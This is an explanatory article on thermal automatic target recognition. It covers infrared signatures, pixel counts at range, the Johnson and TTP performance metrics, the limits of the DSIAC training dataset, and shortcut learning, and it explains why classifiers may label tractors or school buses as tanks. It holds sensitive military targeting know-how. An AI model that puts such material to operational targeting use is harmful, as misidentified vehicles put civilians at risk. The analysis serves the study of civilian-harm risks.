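# Thermal target recognition and why it can confuse a tank with a tractor or a school bus

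## What thermal target recognition does

Thermal target recognition uses software to find objects in images from a heat-sensing camera and sort them into classes such as tank, truck or howitzer. It is part of a wider field, automatic target recognition (ATR), which does the same with data from any sensor, including radar and ordinary cameras. Engineers have worked on ATR since the 1970s. An ATR system may mark a target with a box on a gunner's screen or let a missile pick its own target. Objects that are not targets but look like them to the sensor are called confusers. They can include tractors and school buses, and they are an old and persistent problem in the field.

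### The camera

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, which every object gives off because of its temperature. The amount that reaches the lens from a surface depends on the surface's temperature, how readily its material emits radiation (its emissivity) and what it reflects from its surroundings. The camera turns these differences into a picture, usually in shades of grey, in which a running engine stands out against cool ground. The pattern an object makes in this picture is its thermal signature. Good cameras can tell apart large patches that differ by a few hundredths of a degree.

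Military imagers work in two bands, mid-wave (about 3 to 5 micrometres) and long-wave (about 8 to 14 micrometres). Visible light has wavelengths below one micrometre. High-resolution imagers often need a cooled detector, which makes them expensive and awkward to move, and some take more than ten minutes to reach working temperature. Many long-wave cameras use an uncooled microbolometer, a grid of tiny elements whose electrical resistance changes as incoming radiation warms them.

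Armed forces want thermal cameras mainly because they can pick out warm engines in complete darkness, whereas night-vision goggles need some faint light to amplify. The medium version of the PAS-13, a thermal weapon sight that Raytheon makes for the US military, can detect a vehicle about 4 kilometres away. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) ranks thermal imagers as the US Army's most common battlefield sensor after the naked eye and night-vision goggles. The argument for adding recognition software to the camera is speed. Ratches, a former chief scientist of the Army's night-vision laboratory, reports that a person using such software finds targets in roughly a tenth of the time that a person alone needs.

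### From image to action

Thermal target recognition software starts by cleaning up a single frame, mostly by reducing noise. A detector then marks the regions that may hold an object of interest, and only after that does the software classify the objects. Recognition with other sensors follows the same division. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of work on synthetic aperture radar, which builds up an image from radar echoes, defines the field by two stages. Detection locates possible targets within a large image, and classification assigns each one to a category.

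Between the two stages, the software often cuts the marked region out of the frame. Engineers call this cut-out a chip. *FDCT* (2025), a paper on classifying vehicles from several sensors at once, uses this method on a public collection of visible-light and mid-wave infrared footage. A detector extracts the chips, and a classifier assigns each to one of ten classes, including a pickup, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and a T-72 tank. Other designs combine both stages in one neural network. The best known are the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") networks, which predict boxes and class probabilities directly from the full image. *YOLOatr* (2025) adapts that approach to small targets against cluttered backgrounds in thermal images.

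The system outputs a class label with a score, and it reports a target only if the score passes a threshold set beforehand. If a network labels an image chip "T-72" with a score of 0.81, the system reports a tank at a threshold of 0.7 but nothing at 0.9. According to Ratches, developers usually set the threshold based on how many false alarms the user will tolerate. A lower threshold catches more real tanks but also lets through more false alarms. A tractor that gets a high score as a tank will be reported as one at almost any threshold.

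A false alarm here is any report of a target where there is none, whether the system has picked out a patch of warm ground or a bus. Testers count false alarms per square degree of view for ground sensors and per square kilometre for airborne sensors. Those figures are useful to a gunner who has to check each alarm, but they are little help in judging how often the system mistakes a bus for a target. That requires the false-call rate, which is the share of non-target vehicles that the system labels as targets.

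The last link is the action, which differs widely between systems. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found at least 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting, across all kinds of sensor. In 50 of them, the software only advised a human operator, who decided whether to fire. Another 49 could engage a target without an operator's direct involvement, and most of those were defences against incoming projectiles. Of the rest, 24 were surveillance systems, nearly all unarmed, and public information did not show whether the other 31 could fire on their own. A wrong label from the same software could waste a few seconds of an operator's attention in one system and lead to the destruction of a bus in another.

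### A vehicle, or a tank

Military engineers arrange the questions that one can ask of an image as a ladder. At the bottom is detection: something of interest is there. Ratches gives a ground-combat example for each of the higher rungs. Classification separates tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, recognition separates a truck from a tank, and identification separates an American M1 tank from a Soviet-designed T-72. (The words are a trap for newcomers. In machine learning, "classification" means assigning a label at any level of detail, so that a "classifier" may well be doing what the Army calls recognition or identification.)

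Each rung needs a sharper picture than the one below. In 1957 and 1958 John Johnson, another US Army scientist, had volunteers look at scale models through image intensifiers and measured how much resolution they needed for each task. For an even chance of success, they needed about one line pair across the target for detection, about four for recognition and a little over six for identification. A line pair corresponds to two pixels, so the steps are roughly 2, 8 and 13 pixels across the object. Engineers also use the term "pixels on target" for the number of image pixels the whole object covers. By resolution alone, a vehicle that an observer can just detect at four kilometres must come within about one kilometre to be recognised. Johnson tested human eyes and did not use thermal cameras, so his numbers do not carry over directly to software, though the ordering seems to. Ratches reported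 that the performance of recognition software falls off significantly between detection and the higher rungs, but he could not give representative figures in an unclassified paper.

The ladder also shows why the tractor and the bus are different cases. A bus has wheels, so the software should rule it out when it separates tracked from wheeled vehicles, unless the target list includes wheeled armoured carriers, as many lists do. A crawler tractor runs on tracks, so it passes that test along with the tank, and the software has to tell the two apart at the recognition step.

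Success at detecting vehicles is easily mistaken for success at telling them apart. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames recorded at military sites in France and Norway. The footage included T-62 and T-72 tanks, self-propelled howitzers and armoured carriers, as well as civilian cars and vans. The detectors had learned from everyday visible-light photographs, and the study merged all these objects into a single class, "vehicle", to make a comparison possible. That was sensible for the study's purpose, but it meant that a detector could label both a T-72 and a delivery van "vehicle" without making a mistake.

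Even on this easier task, the strongest model only approached 0.30 in mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for missed objects and wrong detections and is averaged over classes. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on military imagery is still crucial. Their benchmark did not test whether any of the models could tell a tank from a bus, because its only classes were "person" and "vehicle".

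### The target profile

A target profile is the set of sensor conditions under which a system treats something as a target. Richard Moyes developed the term, which comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons policy. His simplest example is the anti-personnel landmine. Its designers intend it for people, but any weight over, say, ten kilograms sets it off, and a goat may weigh that much. Infrared sensors allow a more detailed profile than a mine's spring does. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also uses the term, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists among its examples the shape, the infrared or radar signature, and the speed and direction of a type of military vehicle.

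Moyes draws the problem as two overlapping circles. One contains the things the user intends as targets, and the other contains the things that match the profile. The system responds to real targets where the circles overlap. Tanks that fall only in the first circle are missed because their signature on the day does not fit the profile. The tractor and the bus fall only in the second circle, since they match the profile but nobody intended them as targets. Article 36 gives the example of a commander who means to attack armoured vehicles with a system that responds to the heat of vehicle engines in general. Any civilian vehicle with its engine running then matches the profile.

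Designers can reduce the number of unintended objects that match a profile by making it narrower, but a narrower profile also misses more real targets. They cannot make it match only and all of the intended targets, because a profile is made of sensor readings, which don't capture what people intend to hit. In a podcast, *Target profiles and labels*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) discuss how engineers might base a tank's profile on the heat of its engine. Moyes calls any such profile a "bundle of assumptions about the outside world". Engine heat can identify a tank only when no other warm engines are nearby.

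A neural network's target profile consists of every image that would score above the threshold. Nobody can write that profile down the way anyone could for a landmine, and people learn what it includes largely by trial and error. A tractor looks a bit like a tank, but Moyes adds that the objects that trigger a false match may bear no resemblance to the target that a person would notice. The user of a weapon has a duty to know what its profile covers, and a learned profile makes that duty harder to meet.

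### Choosing a target and following one

Not every weapon with a thermal camera has to recognize targets itself. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguishes two situations that are often both called "targeting". In one, a person has already selected a particular object and sends the weapon against it. In the other, a person names a category, such as enemy vehicles that fit certain parameters, and the system finds a member of it. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy makes a similar distinction. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, and autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it.

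The crudest way to let a machine choose a target is a heat-and-shape trigger, a fixed rule that fires when the sensor readings take a certain form. Some sensor-fuzed anti-armour munitions work like this, and the ICRC counts them among autonomous weapons even though they need no artificial intelligence. Traditional ATR software is somewhat more elaborate. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that it checks whether a signature matches a template in a stored library, and that the criteria for tanks are often just shape and height. A trained classifier uses a rule or template learned from labelled images instead of a hand-made one, and when it chooses the target, the weapon acts on any mistake it makes.

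Unlike a fixed trigger or a target-choosing classifier, a tracker leaves recognition to a person. The person marks an object in the picture, and the software follows it from frame to frame. The software doesn't have to identify the object, so it will follow a bus as readily as a tank. The person may also misread a heat image; Ratches points out that thermal pictures are unfamiliar to normal human vision. Most guided munitions worked this way when Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed them, using autonomy only to reach and hit a target that someone had assigned. The ICRC accordingly excludes "locking on" to a pre-defined target from its definition of an autonomous weapon.

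The British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile can follow a laser that an operator points at the target, or it can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles on its own. In search mode, it reportedly uses high-resolution radar to identify and reject buses, cars and buildings. Norway's Naval Strike Missile, a thermal example used at sea, compares the image from its infrared seeker with stored models of ships. Its maker, Kongsberg, puts the chance of an inadvertent attack on a civilian ship at close to zero. Boulanin and Verbruggen relay both accounts from trade and company sources, without independent test results, and a large ship is much easier to recognise than a tractor behind a hedge. Still, the accounts are reason enough not to rule out a machine that can tell a tank from a bus. Boulanin and Verbruggen give that same distinction, between a tank and a school bus, as an example of what machine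 learning might enable ATR systems to learn.

The claim examined here is that a classifier trained on thermal images of a few kinds of vehicle can label a tractor or a bus as a tank under predictable conditions. These include a set of labels with none that fits a tractor or a bus, too few pixels on the target, and a season or camera that the training images did not cover.

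## What a heat image shows of a vehicle and what it leaves out

At each pixel, a thermal camera records the sum of what a surface emits, what it reflects and what the air in between gives off. FLIR's *The measurement formula*, from a camera maker's manual, gives the formula that the company's instruments use to work out a temperature. If B(T) stands for the radiation that a perfect emitter (a blackbody) gives off at temperature T, the total W that reaches the camera is:

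W = τ ε B(Tₛ) + τ (1 − ε) B(Tᵣ) + (1 − τ) B(Tₐ)

The first term is the radiation emitted by a surface at temperature Tₛ. The emissivity ε runs from 0 for a perfect mirror to 1 for a blackbody. The second term is the radiation the surface reflects from surroundings at temperature Tᵣ. An opaque surface with an emissivity of 0.92 reflects 8% of the radiation that falls on it. The air transmits only a fraction τ of the emitted and reflected radiation. The third term is the radiation the air itself emits at temperature Tₐ.

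The air between a camera and a vehicle alters the temperature the camera reads. In an example from Inside Unmanned Systems' *Radiometric Temperature Measurements*, 100 metres of air on a humid 35°C day lets through 80% of the radiation, and a surface at 50°C reads 47.6°C. The error is this small because the warm air emits radiation of its own, which replaces most of what it blocks. Over kilometres the air blocks more, and everything in the image approaches the same grey as the air.

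For painted vehicles, the first term dominates. With the τ of 0.88 from FLIR's illustration and an emissivity of 0.92, typical of ordinary paint, the vehicle's own temperature gets about 81% of the weight in the sum, its surroundings 7% and the air 12%. For polished metal with an emissivity of 0.1, the shares are 9%, 79% and 12%, so a bare metal panel facing a clear sky can look far colder than it is. The formula also assumes that all the surroundings have the same temperature, although a real vehicle stands between a cold sky and a warm road. FLIR points out that the surroundings and the air matter most for cool objects, because their terms are then relatively larger. The weather therefore affects the look of a cold hull much more than that of a hot exhaust, which stands out in most conditions.

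### Colour, lettering and emblems

People see colour because the eye compares light at several wavelengths, but an ordinary thermal camera measures only the total radiation at each pixel, as Photonis' *How to interpret images from infrared cameras* (2024) explains. Ordinary paints of nearly every colour have an emissivity of around 0.9 in the long-wave band, so a yellow school bus and an olive-green one at the same temperature come out in almost the same shade of grey.

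Lettering mostly disappears too. Two paints side by side on one panel normally share the same temperature, surroundings and air, so the difference between their signals is τ (ε₁ − ε₂) [B(Tₛ) − B(Tᵣ)]. Both differences in brackets are usually small. If the emissivities are 0.93 and 0.91 and the panel is five degrees warmer than its surroundings, the words "SCHOOL BUS" differ from the paint around them by about a tenth of a degree in apparent temperature. A good camera can detect that on a large patch nearby, but not in letters a kilometre away. If the panel and its surroundings are equally warm, the difference is zero for any two paints. A red cross on an ambulance disappears for the same reason, unless it is made of a material chosen to show up in infrared.

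Bright sunlight can make the lettering on a school bus readable in a heat image, because the black letters absorb more of it than the yellow paint does and get warmer. The letters may then fade after sunset. Passengers don't appear through the windows at any hour, because ordinary glass is opaque to long-wave infrared. The camera records only the temperature of the pane and what it reflects.

It is hard to determine how much these losses hinder an observer. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015), a review for Sandia National Laboratories, describes a 2003 test with 12 tanks. For an even chance of success, people had to resolve 7.5 line pairs across the target in visible light and 11.5 in infrared. O'Connor, who ran the test, suspected that details such as paint colour made the difference. In 2008 tests on small boats, people needed more line pairs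 in visible light (4.0) than in mid-wave infrared (2.8). Those visible-light images were greyscale, so they lacked colour too, which is consistent with O'Connor's suspicion but doesn't prove it.

Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1998 compilation in which detection took an average of 1.8 line pairs across 24 infrared tests and 4.6 across eight visible-light tests. The conditions varied too much for a strict comparison, but the figures suggest that a heat image can make an object easier to find even when it leaves out details that would identify it.

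### One vehicle, many signatures

A tank that has just been driven has a hot engine and hot road wheels. *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, a US Army report by Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004), shows such a tank standing out clearly from the ground in a thermal image, and then the same tank after it has cooled. To see the cooled tank, the operator has to turn up the camera's gain, which also amplifies the detector's noise. In the last of these images, the noise hides the tank.

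Weather also changes a vehicle's heat image. The sun heats the side that faces it, and thin panels warm up faster than thick armour. Rain cools the surface and evens out its temperature. Mud covers warm wheels with a layer that has its own temperature. A loaded truck works its engine and tyres harder than an empty one, and the cargo may change the truck's outline. Ratches adds the season, the time of day, and whether the vehicle is moving or firing.

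A vehicle's two sides may also differ in a heat image. The LAV-25, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle, has its exhaust on the right, so its right side looks considerably hotter than its left. Viewing angle also affects whether an observer notices a vehicle. In a 1991 study of tanks in smoke, which Sjaardema and colleagues cite, the chance of detection was over 30% higher from the side than from the front.

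A parked vehicle may almost vanish from a heat image twice a day. Its steel panels warm and cool faster than soil, so it tends to be warmer than the ground on a sunny afternoon and colder before dawn. In between, usually some time after sunrise and again around sunset, the vehicle and the ground are the same temperature. Engineers call this thermal crossover. Only parts with their own source of heat stand out then. After the morning crossover, a hull that was darker than the ground becomes brighter.

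How easily a vehicle is found can depend as much on its surroundings as on the vehicle itself. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs print two thermal images of the same target in the same place, with the same contrast against the ground next to it. The target is easy to find in the first image, where it is the hottest thing in view, but hard to pick out in the second, where nearby objects have warmed up. They estimate that such clutter can change the range at which people find a target by a factor of four, a larger effect than that of almost any feature of the camera.

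### Many vehicles, one signature

Most of the parts that glow in a heat image are ones that any heavy vehicle needs. A tank, a farm tractor and a school bus typically have a diesel engine, an exhaust, and tracks or tyres that warm up as they roll. Armour produces no heat, and a gun is warm only after firing or in the sun. Much of what distinguishes a tank from other heavy vehicles therefore adds little to its thermal signature except through its outline.

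The best remaining cue is the position of the hot parts. Most tanks have the engine at the back, while most farm tractors have it at the front, under a narrow bonnet, with large wheels and a tall cab behind. School buses may have it at either end. At close range, a sharp thermal image should show enough of the layout to distinguish a wheeled tractor from a T-72. But a rear-engined bus and a tank are both long, fairly box-like bodies with one hot end, and a crawler tractor has warm tracks as well as a hot engine. Among military vehicles, Vollmerhausen and Jacobs observe that armoured personnel carriers look much more like tanks than either looks like a truck.

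### Pixels on target

Whether the layout of hot parts is visible depends on how many pixels the vehicle covers. An object's angular size in milliradians is its size in metres divided by its distance in kilometres (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001, *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems*). If each pixel of a camera covers 0.25 milliradians, one pixel spans 25 centimetres at 1 kilometre and 1 metre at 4 kilometres. The table gives the approximate size in pixels of three vehicles seen from the side, excluding the part of the tank's gun that sticks out beyond the hull.

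| Vehicle | Length × height | At 1 km | At 2 km | At 4 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 7 × 2.3 m | 28 × 9 | 14 × 5 | 7 × 2 |
| School bus | 11 × 3 m | 44 × 12 | 22 × 6 | 11 × 3 |
| Farm tractor | 4.5 × 2.8 m | 18 × 11 | 9 × 6 | 4 or 5 × 3 |

At four times the distance, a vehicle covers a sixteenth of the area. The tank shrinks from about 260 pixels to 16.

Thin details disappear first as distance increases. Letters 20 centimetres high are already smaller than a pixel at 1 kilometre. A gun barrel 20 to 30 centimetres thick is about one pixel wide at that distance, and at 4 kilometres it fills perhaps a quarter of a pixel, mixed with the background. A bus window a metre wide spans four pixels at 1 kilometre and one at 4, but the pillars between the windows blur into the glass well before that. The turret remains visible at longer range because it is broad. If it rises 80 centimetres above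 the hull, it is about three pixels high at 1 kilometre and less than one at 4.

Real images are worse than the table suggests because the lens blurs edges and every pixel on the outline mixes vehicle with background. When a tank is only two pixels high, nearly all of its pixels are on the outline.

A vehicle's overall proportions remain visible at longer range than its other features, but they can mislead. At 4 kilometres, a tank about 3.6 metres wide seen from the front covers roughly 4 by 2 pixels, within a pixel or so of a tractor seen from the side. A school bus is longer than either, which should distinguish it, but only if the software has an accurate distance. A tank at 2.8 kilometres covers about 10 by 3 pixels, nearly the same as a bus at 4 kilometres. Some weapons carry a rangefinder. Without one, Ratches writes, software usually estimates the distance, for example by assuming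 flat ground, which can cause significant errors in the distance and therefore in the target's size.

### Johnson's criteria and their replacement

With Johnson's line-pair figures, engineers could quickly turn such pixel counts into a prediction. The figures were averages, with a spread of 0.8 line pairs either way for recognition and 1.5 for identification. Johnson also included a step between detection and recognition, working out which way the object faces, which took 1.4 line pairs. For a combat vehicle, engineers usually counted the line pairs across its height. The 2.3-metre tank in the table would reach Johnson's four line pairs for recognition at about 1.15 kilometres and his figure for identification at about 700 metres.

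Johnson knew that his numbers would change with the viewing angle and the equipment. According to Sjaardema and colleagues, nobody at first expected the numbers to be used outside his branch of the Army, but engineers needed a rule and had no other. Johnson and his colleague Lawson extended the method to thermal cameras in 1974. A 1990 model called ACQUIRE revised the figures to 3.0 line pairs for recognition and 6.0 for identification, and measured the target in two dimensions.

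These figures predict how often people get a vehicle right, but are a poor guide to how often they raise false alarms. Ratches and colleagues note that observers in the field trials behind the thermal version were told to answer only when they were very confident, which kept false alarms extremely low. That restriction doesn't apply to a soldier under fire or a program with a low threshold.

The Army's night-vision laboratory eventually dropped the approach for a different reason. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers called the criteria "fundamentally flawed" in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance* (2004). Johnson's method uses a single number, the finest pattern of bars that an observer can make out at the target's contrast. Two cameras with the same limit get the same score, even if one shows all the coarser detail far more clearly. The limit also reflects little of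 the benefit of digital sharpening, which can improve a picture without changing the finest visible pattern.

The replacement, the targeting task performance (TTP) metric, adds up the visible contrast at every level of detail:

TTP = ∫ √( C / CTF(ξ) ) dξ

Here ξ is the fineness of the detail, C is the target's contrast, and CTF(ξ) is the least contrast that a person can see through that camera at that fineness. The integral covers only the range of detail in which C is above the threshold. Because of the square root, contrast far above the threshold counts for less than contrast just above it. Multiplying TTP by the square root of the target's visible area and dividing by the distance gives N, the number of resolved cycles on the target. The probability of success is then:

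P = (N/V₅₀)ᴱ / [1 + (N/V₅₀)ᴱ], where E = 1.51 + 0.24 (N/V₅₀)

V₅₀ is the value of N at which people succeed half the time. The formula gives an 80% probability of success when N is twice V₅₀ and 24% when N is half of V₅₀. In perfectly clear air, doubling the distance halves N, so an observer who succeeds half the time at 2 kilometres would succeed about a quarter of the time at 4 kilometres.

Experimenters have to measure V₅₀ for each task and each set of vehicles because, as Vollmerhausen and Jacobs put it, "Discriminations are comparisons." Their example is the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq used Soviet-designed T-72 tanks and Egypt, an American ally, owned both Soviet-designed T-62s and American M60s. An Iraqi T-72 was easier to tell from an Egyptian M60 than from an Egyptian T-62, so the range at which a soldier could reliably identify a T-72 depended on which of the two tanks Egypt fielded.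 In an experiment with 12 vehicles, removing three that resembled others in the set raised the probability of identifying the remaining nine at a given range.

A success rate from a test on tanks, carriers and army trucks shows only how well people or software can tell those vehicles apart. If the test included no tractors or school buses, the rate can't be used to estimate how often they would mistake one for a tank.

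### What trained people can tell apart

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs write that thermal images are very difficult for an untrained observer to interpret. The US Army fielded its first thermal sights for anti-tank weapons in the 1970s without materials to teach soldiers how to recognise targets through them. In *CVIPlus*, Dyer and O'Kane attribute the night-time friendly-fire incidents of the Gulf War partly to inadequate training in thermal signatures. In Nextgov's *Site trains soldiers on battlefield IDs* (2000), Stacie Taylor, a scientist at the Army's ground intelligence centre, said that soldiers using infrared sensors still could not easily tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones.

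*Strategy for combat vehicle thermal recognition training* (O'Kane and O'Connor, 1998) describes a test of new training software on 109 soldiers at Fort Hood, Texas. The software taught them the shapes and locations of each vehicle's heat sources, mainly engines and exhausts, and their recognition of combat vehicles improved significantly.

Dyer and O'Kane measured the effect in three experiments with 24, 35 and 67 soldiers. Their program, CVIPlus, contained long-wave thermal images of 14 vehicles from eight angles. Soldiers trained on six or eight of the vehicles, learning cues such as the engine, the exhaust and the heat that friction produces in the suspension. They took the same test before and after training. Scores on thermal images rose by an average of 34% for the vehicles they had studied and by 6% for the others. In two of the experiments, response time for thermal images fell by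 about half, from 15 seconds to 7.7.

The 6% is a rough estimate of how much the soldiers gained simply from seeing the test twice. It also suggests that they had learned particular vehicles rather than a general ability to read heat images. The test conditions made identification easier. The crews had driven the vehicles for 20 minutes before the recording and left the engines idling, so the parts that heat up in use were hot, and the before-and-after test used the closest of four simulated ranges. All 14 vehicles, including the trucks, were military, and the soldiers had to choose from those 14 names.

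Which vehicles people confuse depends on the vehicles' features. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a 1996 study by O'Kane, Biederman and Cooper, who arranged vehicles on a decision tree that split them feature by feature. How often people confused two vehicles correlated closely with their distance apart on the tree. Whether observers could make out the critical features also explained differences in their performance better than range, target size or atmospheric conditions did. A trained person who can see the tracks, the turret and the position of the engine can therefore usually tell a tank from a truck and, with a sharper image, one tank from another. When those features blur together, training helps little. Identical vehicles on opposite sides are even harder to tell apart, because any painted markings that distinguish them may not show up in a heat image.

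### Why early recognition software failed

Software has to work from the same images. In *Performance Considerations In Automatic Target Recognition Systems For Infrared Images*, Benning (1983) gave five reasons why it was not yet good enough to recognise targets on its own: too few pixels on target, random thermal signatures, an unknown viewing angle, segmentation errors and training on inappropriate data.

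Segmentation is the step in which the software separates the vehicle from its background. In a thermal image, this can fail even when there are plenty of pixels. If a parked tank's hull is the same temperature as the ground and its engine is still warm, the software may cut out only the engine and pass the classifier a small bright rectangle, much like the one a tractor's engine could produce.

Benning's analysis was qualitative, so it doesn't show which cause mattered most, but several of them persisted. Twenty-eight years later, Ratches still counted the variability of targets among the most severe limits on the technology. He didn't expect better sensors to solve the problem, since sensors were already "pushing the limits of physics". Developers could, however, change their choice of training data.

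## What the training images contain

Much of the public research on recognising military vehicles in thermal images relies on one collection, the ATR Algorithm Development Image Database. The US Army's night-vision laboratory recorded it, and SENSIAC, a military information centre for sensor research, released it to the public in August 2008. The Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC) now distributes it, and researchers usually call it the DSIAC dataset. *Long-Range Thermal Target Detection in Data-Limited Settings Using Restricted Receptive Fields* (Poster, Hu and Nasrabadi, 2023) describes it as the largest public thermal dataset of civilian and military vehicles.

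### Ten vehicles in one valley

The Army filmed the vehicles in a valley of dry scrubland, from slightly raised ground. Each vehicle drove around a circle 100 metres across while a mid-wave infrared camera recorded it by day and by night and a visible-light camera recorded it by day. The crew repeated this at nine distances, from 1 to 5 kilometres in steps of 500 metres. Each clip lasts one minute, and *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (2020) reports that the vehicle completes two full circles in that time, so each clip shows every side of it twice. Poster and colleagues describe the footage as unobstructed views in favourable conditions, although Kwan, Chou and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning-Based Target Tracking and Classification for Low Quality Videos*, mention desert heat turbulence and dust in some of the visible-light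 clips.

*Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) lists ten targets. Two are civilian, a pickup and a sport utility vehicle (SUV). The others are a T-72, a BMP-2, the wheeled BTR-70 and BRDM-2, a 2S3 self-propelled howitzer, a ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, a D-20 towed howitzer and an MT-LB. The set has no bus, farm tractor or bulldozer. Its only tractor is the MT-LB, a tracked, armoured Soviet military vehicle designed to tow artillery.

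DSIAC's description of the database mentions people, foreign military vehicles and civilian vehicles, but it gives no list or count. The evidence that the database contains no bus or farm tractor therefore comes from lists that researchers have published, and those researchers disagree about other details. *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning* counts 189 infrared clips and 97 visible-light clips of 1,800 frames each, or 340,200 infrared frames and 174,600 visible ones. *FDCT* gives the same two totals the other way round. The first version is more plausible, because ten targets at nine distances need 90 clips for daytime alone and 180 for day and night, and only the infrared camera worked at night.

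Poster and colleagues report 1,680 frames per clip, but a one-minute clip at their stated 30 frames a second would have 1,800. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) puts the total at 600,000 images and says only researchers in NATO countries can obtain them, but DSIAC marks the database as approved for public release. The number of images can't be determined from the database's official size of 185.31 gigabytes.

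A network can learn less from the images than any of these counts suggests. The 340,200 infrared frames amount to a little over three hours of film. A vehicle that circles twice in 1,800 frames turns only 0.4 degrees between frames, so neighbouring frames are almost identical. The film apparently shows one vehicle of each type, always moving and therefore warm. A network can learn how the T-72 in the film looks from every side, but not how a T-72 looks after a night in the rain or how much one T-72 differs from another. If developers split the frames at random, the test set will contain near-copies of training images, which is why Poster and colleagues tested at distances they had kept out of training.

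Other public thermal collections don't fill the gap. *FDCT* also uses a set of 461 pairs of mid-wave and long-wave images with seven labels: a pickup, five American military vehicles and "unknown". Teledyne FLIR, the camera maker, offers more than 26,000 thermal and visible images for research on driverless cars, with labels for buses and trucks but not tanks. A developer can get thermal images of tanks from one source and of buses from another, but combining them creates a new problem.

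### Shortcut learning

In a combined set like that, every tank would stand in scrubland and every bus on a street. A network could label all the images correctly by telling scrub from asphalt, without learning anything about vehicles. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes this problem, in which a model finds an unintended solution that works on its training data but fails when conditions change. The shortcut may rely on the place, the time of day, the camera or anything else that happens to go with the label.

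A simple model shows why training favours such cues. Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, consider a classifier that adds up weighted features to choose between two classes, k and k′. If φ(x) measures how strongly each feature appears in an image x, and E stands for the average over a class, the best weights for class k are:

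w ∝ E[φ(x) in class k] − E[φ(x) in class k′]

A feature gets a large weight if it is common in one class and rare in the other. Suppose that every tank and every bus in the training images has a hot engine, that the turret is visible in 60% of the tank images, and that all the tanks but none of the buses stand in scrub. The engine then gets a weight of 1 − 1 = 0, the turret 0.6 and the scrub 1. A bus in scrub scores 1 as a tank, while a tank on a city street with its turret visible scores 0.6. Deep networks are much more complicated, but Mital and colleagues suggest that the same principle applies to them.

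All the vehicles in the DSIAC dataset drove in the same valley, so a model can't distinguish a tank from a pickup by location alone. But the dataset has only about one daytime and one night-time infrared clip per vehicle at each distance, so anything peculiar to a clip, such as the ground temperature at the time, is also associated with a single vehicle. A detector also has to find the vehicle against the background, and it can do that partly by memorising the background.

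Poster and colleagues found signs that a YOLOv5 detector relied on a vehicle's surroundings in the thermal images. They copied a vehicle it had detected and pasted it elsewhere in the same picture. When they copied the vehicle alone, or with a 50 by 50 pixel patch of ground, the detector missed most of the copies. It found them only when each included 100 by 100 pixels of the original surroundings. A network that could draw on no more than 49 by 49 pixels at a time found nearly all of the copies, so the pasting itself can't explain the failures. YOLOv5 can in theory draw on a region 725 pixels across, wider than the whole image, to find a vehicle that is about 17 pixels long at 3.5 kilometres.

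This shortcut caused the detector to miss vehicles in unfamiliar places. The experiment didn't test whether the shortcut would also cause a network to mistake a tractor for a tank.

### The story of the tanks and the weather

The best-known example of shortcut learning is a story about tanks that probably never happened. In the version that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published in 1992, the US Army trained an early neural network on photographs of woods with and without partly hidden tanks. The network sorted the pictures well, including some left out of training. When the researchers took more photographs in the same woods, it failed completely. Someone then noticed that the original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

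*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects dozens of versions of the story, found no original report behind any of them. The details also vary too much for the story to describe a real event. In some versions the tanks were photographed on a cloudy day, in others the network separates American tanks from Russian ones, and in one the laboratory developed two rolls of film differently.

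The story of a network that learned brightness instead of tanks probably began with a question from an audience member. The online discussion *machine learning and unintended consequences* reproduces an email in which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks in pictures. Fredkin suggested at the talk that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he didn't claim that anyone had checked. The essay connects his memory with a real system for finding tanks in aerial photographs, which Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall built at the company Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. That connection is a reasonable guess. Kanal later wrote that the system worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their research programme also used a filter that keeps edges and discards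 overall brightness, which would have removed the cue Fredkin suspected.

The essay then argues that a modern network is unlikely to fail in this way, because developers routinely vary the brightness of training images, start from networks already trained on a million or more varied photographs, and can check which parts of a picture influence the answer. It concludes that the story exaggerates a real problem. The argument is persuasive for overall brightness, but it depends heavily on training images that come from many people, places and cameras. Three hours of film from one valley lacks that variety.

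### A documented case in radar

The best evidence that target recognition methods can rely on the background instead of the target comes from radar. In the late 1990s, the US Air Force's research laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten vehicles. In 2004 and 2005, Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods scored highly on MSTAR because of the ground around the vehicles, which was the same in the training and test images.

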